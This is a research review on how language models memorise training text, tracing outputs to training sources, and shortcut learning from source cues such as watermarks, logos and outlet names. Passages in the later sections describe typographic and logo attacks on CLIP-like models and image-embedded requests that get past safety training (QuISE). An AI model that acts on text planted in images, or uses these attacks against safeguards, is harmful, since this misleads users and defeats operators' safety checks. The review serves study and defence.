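Frequent passages are more likely to be memorised, but they often differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being simpler. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of repetition by randomly assigning each passage to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. They trained eight main models, with one or eight billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens from the filtered DataComp-LM corpus, and added the passages to the data for four of them. Some passages came from Wikipedia articles written after the corpus's cutoff date, and the researchers removed 7,540 documents that matched any planted text, so they knew how many copies each model had seen.

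For the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably improve its predictions of that passage, but exact recall showed no difference until there were 16 copies. Training on a source can therefore detectably affect a model that can't recite it.

The same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token corpus, and larger models memorised passages after fewer copies than smaller ones. In one-billion-parameter models, text planted only in the first quarter of training was no longer memorised at the end, while text planted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run.

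Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise popular books from Project Gutenberg better than unpopular ones, because other web pages discuss them more. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger models. Such discussion could easily teach a model a book's title, but it apparently does little to help the model reproduce its text.

Models can also learn the information in a source without learning its wording. Wei and colleagues trained some models on varied paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply personal details. With many repetitions, the larger paraphrase-trained model did better than its exact-copy counterpart when the prompt gave only the person's name.

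### Which sources models memorise most

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared six model families with known training data. They sampled 300,000 sequences from each collection in the data and tested whether a model given 32 tokens would produce the next 32. StarCoder, which is trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10 percent of the sequences, while the first OLMo models had rates up to 100 times lower. Within a family, larger models memorised more.

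They conclude that structured text such as code makes up most of what many models memorise. For Pythia 12B, the share is 74 percent. However, their "structural" category for Pythia also includes Enron's emails and the proceedings of the European Parliament, and Wikipedia is in a different category for Pythia than for OLMo 3. Their counts for individual collections are more informative. These are the numbers of memorised sequences in four OLMo 2 models:

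| Collection | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan (instruction tasks) | 12,291 | 14,803 | 17,133 | 19,828 |
| StarCoder data (program code) | 8,188 | 13,729 | 14,447 | 19,185 |
| Wikipedia | 184 | 774 | 1,293 | 2,451 |
| Stack Exchange | 83 | 161 | 280 | 589 |
| Academic papers | 4 | 17 | 81 | 95 |

The largest model recited 6.4 percent of the 300,000 code sequences and 0.8 percent of the 300,000 Wikipedia sequences. The number of Wikipedia sequences recited rose 13-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number for code little more than doubled. Models memorise Wikipedia more than academic papers, perhaps partly because it has many short articles with similar layouts, like the one on Beckert.

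### Starting a passage and continuing it

Lasy and colleagues looked for the connections inside GPT-Neo 125M that start a memorised passage and those that keep it going. They shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting, to find the point where a single token determines whether the model continues the memorised text or produces something new. In one example, the prompt introduces a South Korean fencer. The memorised text ends the sentence there, but the model's top prediction was "who".

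They studied how recitation starts by pairing such prompts with similar, non-memorised biographies in which the model did choose the memorised token. To study how it continues, they compared the prompt followed by the memorised token with the same prompt followed by the model's own choice. They then estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference and searched for the smallest set of connections (a *circuit*) that reproduced most of it.

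The circuit for starting a recitation had 141 connections (0.43 percent of the model's total), and the smallest one for continuing it had 14 (0.04 percent). Disrupting the starting circuit also impaired continuation, reducing the share of memorised next tokens from 97 to 12 percent. The continuing circuit worked poorly on the starting task, but disrupting it reduced recitation of other kinds of text. On code from GitHub, correct memorised tokens fell from 77.6 to 10.2 percent.

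These circuits may be less general than they appear. They worked poorly when Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired text. Many of the examples are also nearly identical biographies, so the starting circuit may partly reflect a choice between a full stop and "who". The researchers doubted that 14 connections could be the whole mechanism.

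Chen, Han and Miyao found that larger models recite text from different collections using largely different attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. They removed heads one at a time and listed the 20 percent that mattered most for reciting each passage. In Pythia 12B, the lists for two passages from the same collection overlapped by 68 percent on average. For two different collections, the overlap was only 15 percent, close to the 11 percent expected by chance. In OLMo 3 32B, a small group of heads, 1.4 percent of the total, was on the list for every collection.

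### Does memorised text have a location?

*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) reviews three conflicting results on where memorisation happens in a model. Stoehr and colleagues linked it to an attention head in an early layer, while Menta and colleagues reduced it by switching off attention in the last layers. Huang and colleagues found no single location. In their account, several tokens in the prompt trigger parts of the passage, and the model fills the gaps with its general knowledge of language.

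Dentan and colleagues try to reconcile these results by separating passages that a model can guess from the prompt, such as repetitive code, from those that it has to recall. They trained small image classifiers on maps of the attention between tokens in Pythia. With the classes "guessed", "recalled" and "not memorised", the lowest F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for any class was 89.0 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for an earlier scheme with four classes. Guessed passages depended more on the early layers and recalled ones on the last layers. Stoehr and colleagues' early-layer result could therefore mostly concern guessing, since 54 percent of their samples were code.

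Eichin and colleagues report results that are difficult to fit into this scheme. They excluded code and passages with repeating patterns, but still found that memorisation developed mainly in Pythia's lower layers. In the one-billion-parameter model, setting about 0.002% of the internal parameters to zero stopped the model from reciting the sampled passages and barely affected its predictions of other text. In models up to that size, disabling one attention head could be enough to stop the recitation.

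The two studies measured different things, however. Dentan and colleagues used classifiers to identify attention patterns that distinguish the classes, but did not intervene in the model. Eichin and colleagues' interventions show which parameters recitation needs, but a component can be necessary without storing the text. One head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages, though the model may need it to recite all of them. Lasy and colleagues similarly suggest that a small, easily disrupted mechanism triggers recitation, while storage is spread more widely through the model.

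Researchers also disagree about passages that occur only a few times in the training data. Eichin and colleagues studied memorised sequences with at most five exact occurrences and found that later training interfered with them less than with highly repeated sequences, which needed continual reinforcement. Dentan and colleagues consider such few-shot memorisation largely an illusion, because these passages often follow templates or have near-copies elsewhere in the corpus. *Hubble* partly supports their view, since four planted copies of a Wikipedia passage made no detectable difference to exact recall.

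These experiments examined attention heads, connections and parameters rather than dictionary features, so none of this work identifies a role for a source-name feature. A direct test would be to ablate the Wikipedia feature while a model recites an article and check whether the text changes.

### Tracing text back to documents

If the training corpus is public, the simplest method is to search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a response from an OLMo model and returns matching phrases along with the training documents that contain them. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, which total 4.6 trillion tokens.

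OLMoTrace uses *infini-gram*, a search engine that lists every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and the search finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. If the full phrase doesn't occur, the search finds the longest beginning that does by checking the entries next to where the phrase would be. OLMoTrace keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens.

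In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and users can open the original web address for most pretraining documents. Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents did not necessarily cause the output and don't count as evidence for it. If thousands of sites contain the same sentence, a match can't show which one the model learned it from.

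Exact search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

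A researcher can trace a feature by searching the training data for the strings that activate it. For "wikipedia.org", this would show how many documents contain the address and which sites they come from, but not which documents led the model to develop the feature.

### Estimating influence

*Influence functions* address the question of cause more directly. They take a training document z and a test text t, and estimate how the model's loss on t would change if z had counted for more in training:

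I(z, t) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t)

The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) give the directions in which small parameter changes would most increase the loss on each text. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. A negative result means giving z more weight would improve the prediction of t.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they want to compare. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of training tokens, which is why OLMoTrace uses exact matches instead.

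*TRAK* (2023) describes one way to check such estimates, called fact tracing. Researchers fine-tune a model on a known set of abstracts and select the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning. A good attribution method should then retrieve the abstracts that state those facts.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) use influence functions to rank training samples by their influence on a part of a model. They replace the loss on the test text with a measure of how well the part does its job, and use only the gradients for that part's parameters.

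They tested this on *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. The researchers retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, leaving out or repeating up to 10 percent of the samples, which they chose for their high influence. Leaving them out delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The most influential samples included XML, LaTeX, database rows and a meaningless string repeating "Aczg". Text that looks like clutter can therefore help a model learn a general skill.

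But the heads did not depend on a few particular documents. Models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar scores, and the heads still developed to some extent when training ignored a random 95 percent of the samples. A Wikipedia feature could also develop without any particular document, but Chen, Luo and Pan's retraining tests covered attention heads, and their work on sparse-autoencoder features is only preliminary.

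Most of these methods are impossible with a closed corpus. Exact search needs the training text, influence estimates need a gradient for each training document, and checking those estimates properly means retraining the model. For a model like Llama, an outsider could search Common Crawl instead, but finding a passage there would show only that it was available online. Companies could offer OLMoTrace for their own models, since it works for any provider with access to the full training data.

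### The evidence needed at each step

The table lists suitable tests for moving from a feature to claims about training and memory.

| Claim | With an open corpus | With a closed corpus but open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the source's name | Swap the name for similar ones and ablate the feature | The same tests |
| The developer trained the model on the source | Search the corpus for the site's pages, using their addresses where available | Developer's disclosure, or recall of hard-to-guess text found only on that site |
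| The model has memorised a passage | Prompt with its opening and compare the continuation, then check how easily a model could guess it | The same test, using a public copy of the passage |

The best controls for memorisation are passages of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training data was collected. If the model completes these as often as the passages being tested, it is probably guessing. In *Hubble*, this comparison is cleaner because the passages the model saw were chosen at random.

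A researcher can show that a model remembers a text without first finding a feature for the source's name. If the model recites 32 tokens of text that is hard to guess, that text was almost certainly in its training data. Other sites copy Wikipedia, so a researcher can rarely attribute the text to Wikipedia's own pages without searching the corpus.

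## When a source mark becomes a shortcut

Recognising a source is harmless in itself. It leads to errors when a model relies on a source cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data but no longer does when the model is used. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. Image models provide the clearest evidence, because an experimenter can add or remove a watermark while changing little else in the picture.

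### The horse classifier

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, a type that has since fallen out of use. It summarises local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a simple linear model. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 percent for the neural network. Across all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier was far behind, at 60.0 percent against 72.1 percent.

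To find out what each decision depended on, the researchers divided the model's output f(x) among the pixels of the image:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

Each pixel was credited with a share of the classifier's score for "horse". For the neural network, most of the credit went to the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, most of it went to the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag.

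Editing the pictures confirmed this. With the tag cut out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits only show the effect on individual pictures, and a tag on a fifth of the images can't explain a score of 80 percent by itself. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the pixel maps for all the horse pictures, they found that the classifier also used other cues, including a horse with a rider, hurdles and other signs of show jumping.

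The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), nobody noticed the tags for years. The test images had the tags too, so models that relied on them scored well on the benchmark. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reproduces the effect in another type of model and explains that it happens because a model has no information during training about which useful cues will be unwanted later.

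The network largely avoided this shortcut, probably because it had already learned from ImageNet what similar animals look like. But it learned a different one, partly recognising aeroplanes by the plain blue padding its developers had added to make the pictures square. Such behaviour is often called "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

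### The watermark on the cardboard boxes

ImageNet has a shortcut in its "carton" class (cardboard boxes). Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of the class's training pictures have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that a domain name or timestamp also often appears in the bottom right corner. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised 48 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of validation pictures overall.

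Li and colleagues then placed a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut", on every validation picture. The table gives accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, carton pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
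| MAE ViT-H/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |
| Average of all models tested | 78.6 | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The watermark made every model worse overall but better at recognising cartons. The exact characters didn't matter much, since none of these models was trained on images with this particular watermark.

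The carton shortcut explains at most part of the drop in accuracy. The watermark raised ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" by 7.6 percentage points but lowered its accuracy by 26.7 points. For the two CLIP models in the table, that probability rose by at most 0.03 points. The characters cover the middle of the picture, which may cause some errors. The change on carton pictures is more specific evidence of the shortcut, but ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so CLIP's 12 points are only six pictures. The CLIP result is still notable because these models were not trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, so CLIP probably learned the same association from the same sellers' pictures.

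Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random strings of seven characters to 998 pictures and measured how well each class score in 20 networks separated the marked pictures from the originals. Chinese characters raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton", and in GoogLeNet, an older network, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them. The scores most sensitive to Latin letters belonged to classes such as "web site" and "book jacket". Lettering is reasonable evidence for a book jacket but not for a broom, so sensitivity to text is not a fault in every class.

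### CLIP's neurons for words and brands

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures from the web with their captions. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so learning to read those words helped with the matching. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes single neurons that respond to a subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". Others respond to particular brands or to watermarks. Unlike the mixed neurons in small language models, most of these could be interpreted without a sparse autoencoder. The researchers judged 76 percent of a sample of 50 to be interpretable.

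A model that treats the word and the object alike is easy to fool with a pen. To measure this, the researchers wrote a short text in eight places on ImageNet pictures and counted how often a classifier built on CLIP gave the answer they wanted. The results in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* are based on 1,000 pictures for each text:

| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Pixels changed | Success rate |
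|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

A "finance" neuron may explain why the model mistakes a dog marked with "$$$" for a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that this neuron responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", and that making it fire can cause the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank. A stricter test would switch the neuron off while the model processes a picture of a dog marked with "$$$", and check whether it recognises the dog again.

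As with dictionary features, a missing neuron does not mean the information is missing. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs from San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron.

### Logos and newer models

Later work covers newer models and marks that don't spell out the wrong answer. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, collected about 87,000 logos, symbols and scraps of text from CC12M, a set of captioned web images. They pasted each mark onto pictures from other classes, kept the marks that most often produced a chosen wrong answer, and then searched for the most effective position. The tasks included identifying a person's age, the country where a photograph was taken and the type of aircraft shown. The misspelling "senors" led the model to classify people as seniors, and brown logos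 led it to predict brown hair.

A pasted logo can cause an error just by covering something important. To rule this out, the researchers counted a mark as successful only if the model still got the picture right with a blank patch in the same place. At a tenth of the image's size, the marks succeeded up to 90 percent of the time, and some combinations of text and logo came close to 100 percent. Text worked best and wordless graphics worst. Marks chosen for one model usually worked on others too, but were less effective on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training objective.

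These rates are for the worst marks out of thousands, placed where they did the most harm, so they don't measure the effect of an ordinary logo. But an attacker needs only a few marks that work, and ten pictures per class were enough to find them. *SLANT* (2024) reports that harmless-looking logos can also lead models to describe people with negative adjectives or to classify harmful content as harmless.

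Other vision-language models have this problem too, not just CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, which tested 99 vision-language models and found that misleading text in a picture lowered accuracy by 26 percent on average. Some newer models can also treat text in an image as an instruction. *QuISE* (2026) describes attacks that get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into a picture. This failure differs from the carton watermark because the model follows what the words mean.

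### Source names in text

A named source can mislead in text too, but it is harder to say when relying on it is a mistake. A newspaper's track record is legitimate evidence for judging an unverified report, but it should carry little weight when the text contains a calculation that anyone can check.

Suppose that 95 percent of the claims under a certain outlet's name in the training data are true. A model that accepts every claim under that name is right 95 percent of the time, while a model that examines only the content is right 85 percent of the time. Training will favour the name. If impostors later write half the claims that carry the name, and only 20 percent of theirs are true, accepting everything gives an accuracy of (95 + 20) ÷ 2 = 57.5 percent. Examining the content still gives 85 percent, assuming that the false claims are no harder to spot. (These numbers are invented.)

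A controlled test would give a model each passage under several names, such as a respected newspaper, an unknown blog and an invented outlet, and ask it to rate the passage each time. Half the passages should be true and half false. If a respected name raises the ratings of both equally, it isn't helping the model tell true from false. The same design works for authors, brands and citations. Citation tests should also include references to papers that don't exist, since a model may respond to the format of a reference.

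Gao and colleagues used a similar design when they found that placing a web address before a question changed the share of correct answers. But they measured answers, not judgements of a passage, and they did not trace the effect to a feature. To trace it, a researcher would ablate a candidate feature, such as one for the outlet's name, and check whether the gap in ratings between outlets narrows more than it does after ablating a comparable unrelated feature.

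### Changing the data and retraining

The obvious remedy is to remove the cue from the training data, by cropping watermarks or deleting bylines and footers, but someone has to know about the cue and find nearly every instance. General quality filtering is a poor substitute. Qraitem and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, were only slightly more resistant to logos than models trained on LAION. DataComp's filters select for image quality and a good match between picture and caption, and a picture with a logo can have both.

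Relabelling keeps the cue but describes it correctly. A caption such as "a cardboard box with a factory's watermark" teaches a model that the box and the watermark are separate things. Qraitem and colleagues suggest better captions as future work. They tested a version that needs no retraining, in which the prompt mentions any text or logo in the picture. It reduced the attacks' success by up to 15 percent and helped least against wordless graphics.

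Another option is to leave the cue in but break its connection with the answer. Li and colleagues did this by placing the watermark on random training pictures, so that it no longer predicted cartons. For text, the equivalent is to swap outlet names at random between articles. This can lower accuracy. In the invented example, a model that can no longer learn anything from the name falls from 95 to 85 percent accuracy on the outlet's genuine claims.

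Retraining methods usually require knowing which examples contain the cue, so that they can give more weight to the exceptions, such as cartons without a watermark. But exceptions are rare, especially when there are several shortcuts. In UrbanCars, an artificial dataset by Li and colleagues, the background and a nearby object each match the type of car 95 percent of the time. Only 0.25 percent of the training pictures (0.05 × 0.05) go against both patterns.

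Fixing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another, which is the "whac-a-mole" problem in the title of Li and colleagues' paper. For example, one ResNet-50 was trained on pictures with altered textures to stop it relying on texture. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary version. But the watermark lowered its overall accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary version, so the training did not make it more sensitive to the watermark in every respect. Li and colleagues propose a method that uses a separate kind of edited picture for each known shortcut, but someone still has to list the shortcuts.

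*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a result by Lin and colleagues that two causal explanations can fit the same training data perfectly but differ on which cue will remain reliable. No algorithm can choose between them from that data alone, so someone has to supply the missing information. An edit that changes a suspected shortcut without changing the correct answer does this, but any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

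### Removing the cue from the activations

Another option is to remove the cue inside the model instead of changing the training data. Bykov and colleagues used a simple version of this when adapting the DenseNet-161 network to a new set of pictures. They ranked the outputs of its second-to-last layer by their sensitivity to Chinese watermarks, discarded the most sensitive and trained a new final layer on the rest. Discarding 0.5 percent greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on watermarks, and discarding up to 10 percent had no significant effect on its accuracy. This method takes little work, but it succeeded on a task where watermarks were of no use, whereas an outlet's name often carries useful information.

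A more precise method removes a single direction. If **h** is the activation vector and **v** is a direction of length one that represents the watermark, the edited vector is

h̄ = h − (vᵀh)v

This sets the component along **v** to zero. But **v** may overlap with directions the model needs. Suppose the "carton" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the watermark direction. For a picture whose activation points exactly in the carton direction, removing **v** lowers the carton score to 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of its original value, even if the picture has no watermark.

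*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) calls this *collateral damage* and measures it in CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. It compares many ways of finding the direction, on tasks that include pictures with planted watermarks. A linear support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between examples with and without the cue, separated the two groups better than the other methods. But it still caused some collateral damage, often more than sparse autoencoders did. The direction that best detects a source cue is therefore not always the best one to remove.

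SHIFT, which Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a person choose which features to remove from a classifier built on a language model's activations. The method estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's decisions. The person then reads the passages that activate the most influential features and marks the features that should be irrelevant to the task. The method ablates the marked features, and the researcher can retrain the classifier with them removed. In the original demonstration, the classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses in biographies where every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the features to remove were those related to gender.

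SHIFT's main advantage is that it needs no labelled exceptions. For an outlet's name, nobody would have to collect false stories from the good newspaper or true ones from the bad blog. But it depends on the dictionary and on the reader's judgement. If the dictionary splits the outlet across several features, removing one leaves the others. If one feature combines the outlet's name with the subjects it covers, removing it also removes information about those subjects. A reader who marks every source feature as irrelevant also removes whatever the classifier had correctly learned about reliability.

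### Looking for shortcuts that nobody suspects

All of these remedies assume that someone already knows the shortcut. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when the shortcut is still unknown. A researcher can look for a known cue by collecting examples and training a probe, but finding an unknown one requires a list of candidates, which the autoencoder's dictionary provides. In an audit, a researcher could rank the features by how well they predict a model's judgements, read the top of the list and perhaps notice a feature for a press agency's footer.

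Peng and colleagues accept that the results for known targets have mostly been poor. Besides the probing comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, they describe a test by Wu and colleagues in which four simpler methods, including logistic regression and a plain prompt, detected 500 concepts better than an autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a concept. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information in the original activations, which puts a classifier based on it at a disadvantage. They also mention more recent studies with better results, and the collateral-damage findings in *SwordBench* are another partial exception.

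*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) gives an example of discovery that involves source cues, from a search for the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. The researchers represented each word with a vector containing 768 numbers from a separate model, which describe the word in its context, and the probabilities that the two compared models gave it. An autoencoder with 3,000 features looked for patterns in these vectors. The researchers kept a feature only if the two models clearly differed on the words that activated it most, for instance by a median of more than 0.1 in probability.

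For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the resulting groups included compressed-archive file extensions in URLs, mentions of original illustrations in HTML file documentation, and double commas separating entries in church registers. Researchers would probably not have chosen these categories in advance, but the categories describe text on which the models perform differently, not features inside either model. Tjuatja and Neubig also judged the method mainly by inspecting its results, so their study can't establish that an autoencoder finds more than ordinary clustering would.

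Other methods can discover shortcuts too. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding by clustering pixel maps, after manual inspection of the maps had missed it. To make the strongest version of their case, Peng and colleagues would therefore need to compare the methods directly. Researchers could plant several hidden source cues in a dataset, then count how many each method finds and how many false leads it produces.

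In images, a feature can be most active away from the part of the picture that caused it to activate. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, examined the first 100 features at each layer of a CLIP model and found this in about 14 percent of those at layer 22. One feature, labelled "despair", peaked on the floor but depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere. A watermark feature could peak on plain background, and an auditor who looked only there would miss the watermark. The auditor can avoid this mistake by cutting the suspected mark out of the picture and running the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses.
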